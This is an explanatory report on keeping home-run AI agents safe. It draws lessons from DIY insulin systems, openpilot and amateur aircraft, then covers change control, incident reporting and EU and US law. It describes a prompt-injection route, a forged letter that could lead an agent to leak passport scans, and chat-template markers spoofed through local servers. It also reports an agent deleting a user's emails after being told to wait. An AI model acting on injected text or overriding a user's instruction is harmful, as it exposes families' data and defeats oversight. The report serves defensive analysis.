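| Approval that considers whether a command fits the task | Experimental | The developers are still working out when to ask |
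| Signed releases, integrity checks for skills, limits on model costs | Listed as goals | The programme page gives no results |

The developers also turn past advisories into automated checks. They had 148 rules that look for known kinds of flaw in proposed code changes. This resembles a regulated maker's practice of tracing a fault to its cause, and it helps every user who installs the next version. It provides less assurance about installations that users have already modified.

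### Small models that run at home

Using a local model would keep the passport scans from the developer of a remote one, but ordinary computers can run only fairly small models. OpenClaw's documentation warns that smaller models are generally easier to manipulate and advises against using them for agents with tools. If a user has to use one, it recommends running every session in a sandbox and turning off web access unless the user tightly controls what the agent reads.

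Microsoft's Fara-7B, released in November 2025, is one of the small models designed for computer use. It has seven billion parameters, works from screenshots of web pages, and can run on a laptop. Microsoft trained it to stop at "critical points", such as a purchase that needs the user's consent. In Microsoft's safety test, it refused 82% of 111 harmful tasks. The test mostly covers users who ask for something harmful, and doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes on harmless requests, such as deleting the wrong photograph. Microsoft recommended running the model in a sandbox and keeping it away from sensitive data. The papers that introduced UI-TARS and OpenCUA, two other open models, focus on how many tasks the models complete.

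Small open models are also less dependable. The three that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested on OSWorld had far lower pass^3 scores than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The software that runs a local model can create a further weakness. Models use special markers to distinguish the user's messages from other text. Some local servers also treat these markers as genuine inside a file, so the model could read text in a forged letter as a message from the user. A tester who changed only the server could therefore get a different injection rate from the same model. OpenClaw does remove common markers from outside content before the model receives it.

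For the Family folder, a small local model would be reasonable if it had no network access and could only propose where each file should go. The parent would gain privacy, and the harness's checks would limit the effect of the small model's extra mistakes.

### What user control makes possible

The clearest benefit of local control is that private data stays on the user's machine. Local control also lets the user freeze a configuration. If the model, harness and add-ons all run locally and never change, last year's test results still apply to this year's runs on similar folders. Users of a remote model can't ensure that it stays the same.

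Freezing a version also preserves its security flaws. An installation frozen in early January 2026 would still contain CVE-2026-25253. The trade-off is much better for an agent with no internet connection and no new add-ons, since most attackers cannot reach it. The forged letter could still arrive as a file, but the agent could not send the passport scans anywhere.

Open source code lets outsiders check a maker's claims. Researchers could study hundreds of OpenClaw advisories alongside the code that contained each flaw because that code was public. Most parents will never read the code, but they can benefit if someone else examines the same version they have installed.

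Letting users decide when to update can limit the harm from a bad release. Suppose a new version destroys a folder in one run out of 1,000, and a vendor installs it on a million home computers overnight. If each household runs it once the next day, about 1,000 lose a folder. If users install the update themselves and only 1% do so on the first day, about ten lose a folder, and the other users may hear about the problem before they update. But the same delay leaves people exposed when the new version has an urgent security fix.

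Users can also set stricter limits than a vendor would choose. OpenClaw has a "cautious" preset that prompts the user before running any command that isn't on an approved list. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which restricts OpenClaw's network and file access. This is NVIDIA's account of its own product. The default rules still allow connections to several services, including GitHub and Telegram. A parent could block these connections, but a vendor selling a general-purpose assistant would be reluctant to.

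### Should safety duties follow control?

One position is that whoever controls a part of the system should be responsible for its safety. A volunteer who publishes a harness can't know that a stranger will give it access to a bank account, and may have no way to stop it, so responsibility would fall to the stranger, who controls that decision. OpenClaw's documentation roughly reflects this position by treating anyone who can change the configuration as a trusted operator.

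This argument works well for deliberate choices. OpenClaw lets users install a plugin that its scanner has flagged, but the name of the option begins with "dangerously". A hobbyist who types it has made a choice that the developers tried to discourage. The argument is weaker for a parent who never opened the settings, because the developers chose the default. Users can also have less control than they appear to. Summer Yue owned the computer and chose her agent's permissions, but she couldn't use her phone to stop it.

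The opposing position is that makers must design for changes they can foresee. Medical-device makers already have to consider foreseeable misuse, and some changes to agents are easy to foresee. According to OpenClaw's roadmap, prompts arrive faster than people can read them, and users turn them off within minutes. A maker who knows this can't reasonably base a safety claim on the prompts staying on.

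Critics of this position worry that it would drive volunteers out or push makers to lock their products, which would take away the benefits of local control. Makers also can't anticipate every add-on.

The two positions conflict less if the duty depends on the decision. The maker would be responsible for the defaults and for what happens after common changes, such as a larger folder or fewer prompts. The user would be responsible for removing a protection after a clear warning about what it prevented. For this to be fair, the harness would have to detect when an installation no longer matched a tested configuration. It could then show the parent which claims no longer held, and perhaps keep the agent from changing any files until the parent decided what to do.

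## How have regulated fields treated systems that users build or modify?

Regulators have mostly tolerated people building or modifying safety-critical equipment, on terms that depend on who could get hurt and whether anyone is selling a product. Patients with diabetes have built systems that set their insulin doses, drivers have fitted their cars with open-source steering software, and hobbyists fly aircraft they built themselves.

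### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin. Too little lets blood glucose rise dangerously, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. An insulin pump delivers a steady background flow, called the basal rate, and larger doses at meals, called boluses. Around 2015, patients and their relatives published OpenAPS, open-source software that reads a glucose monitor every five minutes and adjusts the pump. Loop does a similar job from an iPhone, and AndroidAPS from an Android phone. Users set these systems up themselves and bear the medical risk.

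The basic OpenAPS prediction is simple enough to check by hand:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × active insulin)

If someone's glucose is 180 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL, 2 units still active should bring it down to about 100 mg/dL.

The designers assumed that their software might malfunction, so they limited what it could do. OpenAPS explains that its original algorithm, oref0, can't give boluses, because pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they deliver one. A bug that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal dose. The algorithm can only set a temporary basal rate, and repeating that command only extends how long the rate lasts. The rate can't exceed the pump's own maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, or four times the current scheduled rate, whichever is lowest.

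For a patient whose scheduled insulin rate is now 0.8 units an hour and peaks at 1.2, the cap is 3.2 units an hour. If the software crashes after one 30-minute command at that rate, the patient gets 1.2 extra units and the pump returns to its normal schedule. OpenAPS argues that a patient can offset even the worst malfunction by eating carbohydrates. This is reasonable for someone who is awake, but a bug that kept renewing the command while the patient slept would deliver 2.4 extra units every hour.

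A later algorithm, oref1, does give small boluses. It first checks the pump's records and reservoir for insulin it hasn't accounted for, and limits each dose to a third of what the patient seems to need. AndroidAPS users must work through a series of objectives and start the ninth before they can turn these boluses on, according to the project's *Key AAPS features*. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* lists the app's fixed limits on the basal rate as 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for most adults. Loop users set their own maximum basal rate and bolus, and the glucose level below which Loop stops delivering insulin.

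In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after receiving a report of an insulin overdose in a patient who combined an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorised dosing system. According to Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019), the agency couldn't tell whether the sensor had given false readings or the software had misread the sensor's signal. The agency accused companies of illegal marketing but only advised patients, telling them to use devices it had reviewed.

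The evidence was thin at the time. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* cites a search that found six observational studies, two case reports and one anecdotal study, all small and self-reported. It also describes the design of CREATE, a 24-week randomised trial at four sites in New Zealand, whose results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The researchers assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. About half of the 97 were children.

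The main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or diabetic ketoacidosis (an emergency caused by too little insulin). Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

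The trial provides strong evidence of benefit but much weaker evidence about rare harm. The 44 users contributed about 20 person-years, so by the rule of three the rate of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as 15 events per 100 person-years. They also all used the same equipment and software, so the trial tested only one configuration.

Studies of people who choose their own set-up are less rigorous but closer to ordinary use. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people for six months after they started using Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, though the study had no comparison group. *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients* (Ventura, Messias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil and found an average time in range of 78.5%.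 According to *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023), a randomised trial with 20 people raised no safety concerns, but each treatment period lasted only four weeks.

Tidepool, a non-profit with staff among Lum's co-authors, later turned Loop into a product called Tidepool Loop. It took on the duties of a medical-device maker and obtained FDA clearance in January 2023 for people aged six and over, but patients could not get the product with a pump until 2025. Hobbyists can still build the original Loop, but Tidepool is responsible only for its own version when used with the devices it supports.

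Users still influence how well a system works after regulators clear it. Many authorised systems send alarms through the patient's own phone. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises an FDA alert about cases where users thought they had set up alarms correctly, but the phone didn't deliver them or the user didn't hear them. Some of these cases may have contributed to deaths.

### Driver assistance from a download

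In 2016 George Hotz's company, comma.ai, planned to sell a $999 device called the comma one that would steer, accelerate and brake certain Hondas and Acuras. That October NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to the company. Tobe (2016), in *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance*, quotes the legal basis, which was that an "aftermarket upgrade" is motor vehicle equipment, so comma.ai had the legal duties of a manufacturer.

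*These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) reproduces the regulator's questions. The regulator asked which roads, areas, speeds, traffic, weather and driver inputs the device could handle safely, which is in effect its operating envelope. It also asked what testing supported the answer and what the device would do in an unsupported car. It threatened fines of up to $21,000 a day for failing to reply, and urged the company to delay sales until it could ensure safety. Hotz cancelled the product instead, though Tatarevic thought he could have answered in a day. That seems optimistic for the question about testing, which is the hard part of any safety claim.

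At the end of November 2016, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, and plans for the hardware. George Hotz of comma.ai reasoned that NHTSA could recall a product only if someone sold it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Ex-Hacker George Hotz is Giving Away Self-Driving Software*. He also compared publishing plans to free speech, according to *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit* (Webber, 2016). The company later went back to selling hardware, but owners install the driving software themselves. NHTSA still acts against sellers. In 2018, it demanded an end to US sales of Autopilot Buddy, a gadget that stopped Teslas from warning drivers to hold the wheel.

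Openpilot is relevant to agents because its safety firmware is separate from its main software. The main software determines where the car should go, but its commands pass through a small controller called the panda. The panda forwards them only while the driver has cruise control engaged, and it stops as soon as the driver presses the brake. It also limits how sharply the car can steer or accelerate, whatever commands it receives. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai post, argues that functional safety therefore doesn't depend on the neural network. Users can change the driving model, the interface or the sensors, as long as they leave alone the panda's code and the camera that monitors the driver.

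This small layer relies on another that comma.ai didn't build. Steering motors can overpower a human, so their makers limit the commands meant for driver assistance, and openpilot uses only those commands. At highway speed, someone who used the automatic parking commands instead could make the motor apply far more force, and an external limiter might not catch it. A harness similarly depends on the operating system to enforce its folder restrictions.

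The limits also depend on the driver to react quickly. According to the company's *Safety* page, the strongest steering allowed can move the car a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) uses 1.8 seconds as an average driver's reaction time. At a constant sideways acceleration, the car would move about four metres sideways in that time, which is more than the width of most lanes. Drivers with their hands on the wheel would probably feel the pull and react sooner.

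Limiting the commands sent to a car doesn't help when it fails to brake. When the 2018 researchers injected faults into openpilot in simulation, 10.9% of the faults that took effect led to a hazard without any alert. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), every simulated attack on the car's perception ended in an accident unless the researchers added further protection. Comma.ai has replaced its driving model several times since 2018, according to *openpilot 0.11*, so the older result may not apply to the current version.

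Changing the model can also expose problems elsewhere in the system. *DrivingBench* (2026) connected general-purpose vision-language models to a Toyota Corolla through openpilot. In calibration runs, the car reached 1.6 to 2.4 metres per second after requests for 0.8 to 1.5. A first fix, to openpilot's general controller, had no effect. The cause was in the Toyota-specific code, which accumulated the difference between requested and actual acceleration while the car stood still.

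The company reports that users have driven more than 100 million miles with openpilot installed and that the software was driving for about 56% of them. Even if nobody died in those 56 million miles, they would be only a fifth of the 275 million death-free miles needed to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. A person was supervising throughout, so the record measures the safety of the driver and software together.

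### Aircraft built at home

Amateur-built aircraft have the most formal rules of the three. In the United States, a builder can get an experimental certificate if amateurs made the major portion of the aircraft for their own education or recreation. This requirement, known as the 51% rule, allows kits but is meant to stop companies from selling finished aircraft that skipped certification. The aircraft doesn't have to meet the design standards for certified aircraft, so an FAA-approved inspector checks it and its records without vouching for the whole design.

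The certificate comes with operating limits. A new aircraft normally spends its first 25 flight hours in an assigned test area, or 40 if its engine and propeller aren't a certified combination, usually without passengers. The pilot has to show that the aircraft is controllable at its normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics. A major change, such as a different type of propeller, requires at least five more hours of testing. Even after testing, the owner can't carry passengers for money, must warn any passengers that the aircraft is experimental, and must display a notice that it doesn't meet the federal safety rules for standard aircraft.

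These limits haven't made amateur-built aircraft as safe as certified ones. A 2012 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that amateur-built aircraft made up about 10% of the general aviation fleet but had 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. Their fatal accident rate per aircraft was roughly 2.4 times that of the rest of the fleet. The gap per hour flown is wider because amateur-built aircraft tend to fly fewer hours. Pilots and types of flying also differ, so construction can't explain the whole gap.

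More than half of the accidents in that year involved aircraft that the current owner had bought used. The majority-build rule ensures that the builder learned how the aircraft works, but someone who buys it later doesn't acquire that knowledge with it. Users who download another person's agent configuration have the same problem, and downloading one takes only a few seconds.

### Borrowing the safeguards

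| Field | What limits the system | How permission grows | Where incidents come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-built insulin systems | Dose ceilings, with a return to the pump's schedule | AndroidAPS unlocks functions by objective | User communities; voluntary reports to the FDA |
| openpilot | Firmware between the software and the car | A new car brand needs its own safety code and tests | Drives uploaded to comma.ai; public bug reports |
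| Amateur-built aircraft | Rules on where, when and with whom it may fly | Flight testing comes before passengers | NTSB investigations |

Only aviation has a usable accident rate, because owners must register their aircraft and investigators count the accidents. The insulin and driving communities can learn a lot from an individual failure, but neither has a complete count of users or harms.

A harness could stage permission for the Family folder in a similar way. At first the agent would only propose moves. After the parent had accepted three proposals without corrections, the agent could move files in a copy of the folder, and later in the original, always with the hash check on. If the model changed, the agent would go back to proposing moves, as an aircraft goes back to an earlier stage after a major change. Three good runs are weak evidence, since by the earlier calculation they only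 rule out a failure rate above 63%. The trial period is more useful for teaching the parent what the agent does and for limiting the harm from early mistakes.

Temporary basal rates expire, so an insulin pump returns to a known schedule if the software stops responding. As another safeguard, an agent's permission to delete files could also expire at the end of each run, instead of lasting until somebody remembers to withdraw it.

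Communities can also protect a safety layer without locking it. Anyone can modify the panda's code, but comma.ai bars modified versions from using the openpilot trademark and requires them to pass the full set of safety tests. It bans versions that break its rules, and their users, from its servers. *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, from the popular modified version sunnypilot, forbids changes such as weaker driver monitoring and warns of the same bans. The threat of a ban works because users want the company's services, so it is less effective against someone who runs everything locally.

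### How far the comparison goes

The people in these communities are unusual. Lum's participants were already managing their diabetes well before they installed anything, with an average HbA1c (a measure of long-term glucose) of 6.8%, below the common target of 7%. Building an aircraft can take years, but a parent can install an agent in under an hour. If millions of people do so, many will never read a warning or complete an objective. Good results among enthusiasts therefore don't show that a similar approach would work for everyone. The New Zealand trial partly addresses this concern for insulin, because researchers trained and supported the participants, but few families would get such help with an agent.

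The hazards are also easier to define. An insulin system controls the dose of one drug and gets a new glucose reading every five minutes. Engineers can limit a car's steering angle and speed without knowing where the driver wants to go. The hash check is just as simple, but there is no numerical limit for when an email reveals too much.

The greatest difference may be who gets hurt. A patient who builds an insulin system mostly risks their own health, though parents also make this choice for young children. A modified car can also endanger other road users, which was one of NHTSA's concerns in 2016. Aviation protects other people by keeping test flights away from crowded areas and warning passengers before they board. An agent with access to the parent's email could, soon after it is set up, send the children's passport scans to everyone in the address book, and neither the children nor the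 contacts agreed to take part in a test.

The parent could keep email and other accounts disconnected during the trial period. This would protect outsiders, but a month of tidying files wouldn't show how the agent handles messages. Messaging would need a separate trial, perhaps one in which the agent could write drafts but had no way to send them.

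## Who must keep an agent safe after release?

A month-long trial shows how one version of an agent behaves, but the vendor may replace that version before the trial ends. Makers of aircraft and medical devices also change their products after release, but regulators require them to assess each change, investigate reported problems and tell the authorities about serious ones. Nobody has to do all of this for an agent that tidies a family's files, although European law recently began to require parts of it.

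### How regulated makers control changes

Aviation suppliers start with a change-impact analysis. Engineers trace the changed code to the requirements it implements, the tests that check them and the related hazards. They also look for indirect effects, such as a longer delay in another function. The analysis determines what they must retest and whether the authority must approve the change before anyone installs it.

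If a harness maker adds support for a new phone's photo format, the links would lead engineers to the hazard that a conversion drops the date and location, so they would need to repeat the conversion tests. The function that prevents files from being overwritten needs no new tests if the new code is properly separate from it. A new model has no such links, so engineers would have to assume that any of its decisions could have changed, including which pictures it classifies as duplicates. Only their evidence for the overwrite function and the hash check would remain valid.

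IEC 62304, the medical software standard, also requires a process for resolving problems. The maker writes a report on each problem, investigates the cause and decides whether it affects safety. If the maker chooses not to fix it, it must record why. Fixes go through the same change control as any other modification, and the maker warns the people who need to know. The maker must also look for trends across reports. If fifty parents report in the week after an update that they can't find a retouched photograph, there is probably a fault, even though any one of them may have misplaced the photograph.

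Reviewing every change in full would be slow for AI software that its maker retrains often. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. A maker that follows its approved plan can release those modifications without another submission.

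A similar plan for the folder agent might let the vendor replace the model once the new one had completed 3,000 runs on realistic folders without losing a file, provided the hash check and permissions stayed the same. The vendor would release the new model to 1% of households first, and go back to the old one if any of them lost a picture. Permission to send email would fall outside the plan, because it creates hazards that those tests don't cover. Of the practices used for regulated software, this kind of plan probably suits agents best. But somebody outside the company needs to approve the plan and check that the vendor follows it, and consumer agents have no equivalent of the FDA.

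### Mandatory and confidential reports

American medical device makers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to such harm if it happened again. The deadline falls to five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Anyone can search many of these reports, but the FDA warns against calculating failure rates from them.

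Aviation also has a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the FAA, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People would surely be less frank if they had to report directly to the agency that can suspend their licence.

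Agent developers have the most reason to keep quiet about near misses, since a list of them could help someone who sues the company. A neutral body might persuade developers to share more. It would also need reports from ordinary users, who risk embarrassment but no penalty and often don't know which version of the agent they were running.

### When evidence expires

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system is valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged. If the model, prompt, policy, tool, skill or workflow changes, the developer should document the change and retest the affected parts. They would also apply this to changes a system makes to itself. For example, if an agent concludes that screenshots are junk and saves that as a rule, the agent with that rule needs testing as a new configuration.

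How demanding this is depends on which changes count as material. If nearly every update counts, an OpenClaw user who installs them all might never have valid evidence, and testers couldn't keep up with the thousands of possible configurations. A looser definition could let a vendor avoid new tests by declaring that its new model was much like the old one. For ordinary code, change-impact analysis can determine what needs retesting. When a model changes, it would be safer to assume that the old evidence no longer holds until new tests show otherwise.

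Pan and colleagues want developers to connect failures to repairs through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a long-established method in reliability engineering. In the folder example, it would work like this:

1. The harness records a lost photograph, its severity, and the exact configuration.
2. Engineers find the cause, such as a comparison that ignores edits to a picture.
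3. They make a repair, which could mean retraining the model, narrowing a permission or adding a check.
4. They compare the failure rate before and after the repair.

The last step requires a record of exposure, meaning how much people used the agent. Pan and colleagues show why, using California's self-driving car test reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, usually without a crash. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's cars had driven far fewer miles. Per thousand miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox 0.593, about seven times as many.

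They then modelled the expected number of disengagements for each company in month t as

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and a negative β means improvement. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's appeared to fall by about 2%, with β = −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest model assumes. Allowing for that raised the standard error to 0.016, so the apparent improvement could easily have been chance. A vendor that celebrated a quiet month after an update could make the same mistake. Outsiders couldn't check its claim, because no public data set records how much people use consumer agents.

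### A model that changed in the middle of a job

Sebastien Guillemot lost his 700 GB home directory in August 2026 after a change he hadn't requested. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and delete it afterwards. Fable proposed extra code to avoid deleting files still in use, and Guillemot told it the result was too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched the model to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8.

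Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete, and it did. But the test's clean-up step, which used the same variable name as the test itself, deleted the home directory. Guillemot noticed and stopped it too late.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch contributed, because Fable is better at coding and might have noticed the clash. This is conjecture. Programmers of all skill levels reuse variable names by mistake, and nobody seems to have repeated the job with and without the switch, as Wang and colleagues did for other incidents.

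Whatever effect the switch to another model had, it made evidence about Fable's behaviour a poor guide to the rest of the job. The harness switched models as a precaution, so banning such switches would be a mistake. The vendor could instead test every fallback model in the same harness before release. It could also block deletions after a switch until the new model had reviewed the job from the start.

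### What a vendor sees and what nobody sees

A vendor that hosts the whole agent can record every screenshot, proposed action and model version. It can compare thousands of households before and after an update, and withdraw the update within hours. It will still miss some harm, because a parent may notice a missing photo only after the vendor has deleted its records of the task.

With an open-source harness and a remote model, the model's developer can see what the model proposed but not what happened to the files. If everything runs locally, outsiders depend entirely on the parent's report, and even the parent may struggle to work out what happened if the agent used the parent's own account. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on a NIST post from August 2026, describes how running agents under a user's own account makes it hard to manage each agent as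 a separate actor.

Developers could collect failure counts without collecting the family's files. The oldest method is randomised response. Each month, the harness secretly flips a coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether a file was lost. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about a particular household. If the true share with a loss is p, the expected share of "yes" reports is

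y = 1/4 + p/2

so the developer can estimate p as 2y − 1/2.

The coin flips make rare failures hard to detect. With a million households, the margin of error is about 1,700 households, so 1,000 could lose photographs without a clear sign of it in the results.

Secure aggregation is far more precise. A harness that has recorded one loss might send 734 to one organisation and −733 to another. Each number looks random by itself, but when the two organisations add what they received and combine their totals, the random parts cancel and leave the number of losses. They can then add a little noise, typically three or less, so that the total reveals almost nothing about any one household. The same method can count runs, which supplies the exposure that Pan and colleagues want.

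The two organisations must not pool their individual records, and a modified harness could send false numbers. The count omits losses that the harness didn't detect and households that declined to take part, and it doesn't explain causes. To help explain them, the harness could prepare a report listing the versions, settings and sequence of actions, with random labels in place of file names, and let the parent read it before sending it. Hashing the names would protect them less, because anyone can hash "passport.pdf" and look for a match.

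### European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the owner's computer or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes the destruction of data, and the directive's introduction mentions files deleted from a hard drive.

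The directive would cover less of the Family folder than a parent might expect. If the agent deletes photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but there is usually no loss to compensate if a backup restores them for free. If nobody can recover them, the family would have to put a price on them, and compensation for distress depends on national law. Files that the parent also uses for work are excluded, so most of Guillemot's directory might not have qualified. A leaked passport scan falls under data protection law instead. The directive also excludes money lost on unwanted eggs, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises for companies that sell agents under their own brand.

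The directive gives makers continuing responsibility for software they can still update. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a maker can't defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This would help a parent whose vendor holds the logs, but would help much less if logs could only have been stored on the parent's machine and logging was off.

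Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption ends if they charge for the software, or if they take personal data in exchange and use that data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A laptop maker that builds a volunteer's harness into its product can be liable for the harness, but the volunteer isn't. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market also counts as its manufacturer. Changing the settings at home doesn't make a parent the manufacturer.

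Responsibility is less clear when products are used together. According to a European Parliament summary, one test of whether a product is defective is the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A model developer might therefore have to consider popular harnesses, but merely allowing a harness to connect doesn't make the developer responsible for the harness.

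Member states have to put the directive into effect through national law, and progress has been uneven. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as still at an early stage. If a country misses the deadline, a parent there would generally have to rely on the old rules for the time being. Britain's Law Commission has proposed similar treatment of software, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

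Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). A commercial maker would have to report a flaw like the one behind the one-click attack on OpenClaw if criminals were exploiting it. It is less clear whether a maker must report a case with no attacker, such as an agent misunderstanding a request and deleting a folder. The act's main duties, including security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, apply from December 2027.

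Volunteers who publish software without a commercial purpose are outside this act as well. The act also has a middle category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they have narrower reporting duties than manufacturers and can't be fined under the act. A harness project has a steward only if an organisation supports it in this way, so a maintainer working alone would not qualify.

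The EU's AI Act imposes few duties in connection with most consumer agents. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes the Act's risk classes, which attach the heaviest duties to systems used in areas such as employment, education and essential services. Those duties now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that sorts photographs would be subject to transparency duties at most. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must report serious incidents, but the loss of one family's pictures would probably not count as one. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as its operators. A small-business owner who sets up the same agent to rank job applicants could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

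Under these laws, not every harmful act by an agent is grounds for compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies behind one system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing liability rules back. Italy has introduced its own rules, and since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to seek disclosure of evidence, benefit from a presumption about causation that the defendant can rebut, and claim directly from the defendant's insurer.

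### American law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents, so injured people mostly rely on state law, which developed its strict product-liability rules for physical goods. Some courts have allowed claims that treat an app's design as a product, but others have been reluctant to extend the rules to software. Many states also restrict claims for purely financial losses. A vendor's terms of service may limit what a customer can recover, whereas the EU directive doesn't let makers exclude their liability by contract.

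A parent could instead argue that the vendor was negligent or misled customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company that advertises "your originals are always safe" needs evidence for it. Purchases are a further problem because in nearly every state an electronic agent can legally form a contract without a person reviewing it. The shop may therefore be entitled to keep the money for the eggs.

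Incident reporting is similarly limited. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report certain critical incidents to the state. The law covers catastrophic risks and dangerous losses of control, not much smaller harms such as an agent deleting a folder of photos.

### Voluntary standards

NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. One related project covers how computers identify an agent and decide what it may do. The project's concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST published ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

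Under NIST's principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from its user's. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also cover consumer agents. For the Family folder, they would mean giving the agent its own account, which expires after the job, and keeping a log that it can't edit. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide with worked examples is still to come.

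On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for handling incidents. It uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to deployers of such agents, but it contains no instructions for a parent at home.

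It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits on a task or human oversight. Summer Yue's case seems to fit, because the agent deleted her emails after she had told it to wait. The forged school letter would not, because the definition counts an action caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed. That distinction would not help a family that loses its passport scans, though conventional security reporting might cover the case.

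The recovery steps resemble regulated maintenance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them as rebuilding from verified versions, checking that monitors and permissions work, and confirming that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Developers should also preserve logs, notify affected parties and voluntarily share near misses with the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this kind of ongoing sharing from formally notifying an authority. Aviation makes the same distinction, but it also gives legal protection to people who admit mistakes, which the October practices can't do.

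In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include notifying victims, but they are voluntary, so a developer can ignore them. According to National Law Review, the practices will probably become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and a company that ignored them could then find it harder to defend a negligence claim. Courts have had little opportunity so far to decide this.

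### Who each instrument binds

| Instrument | Model developer | Harness maker | Add-on author | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, through national law | Yes, if supply is commercial | Yes, if supply is commercial | Yes, if supply is commercial | No, unless they modify the product substantially and market it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for software it markets and remote services that software needs | Yes, if commercial; lighter duties for stewards | Yes, if commercial | No |
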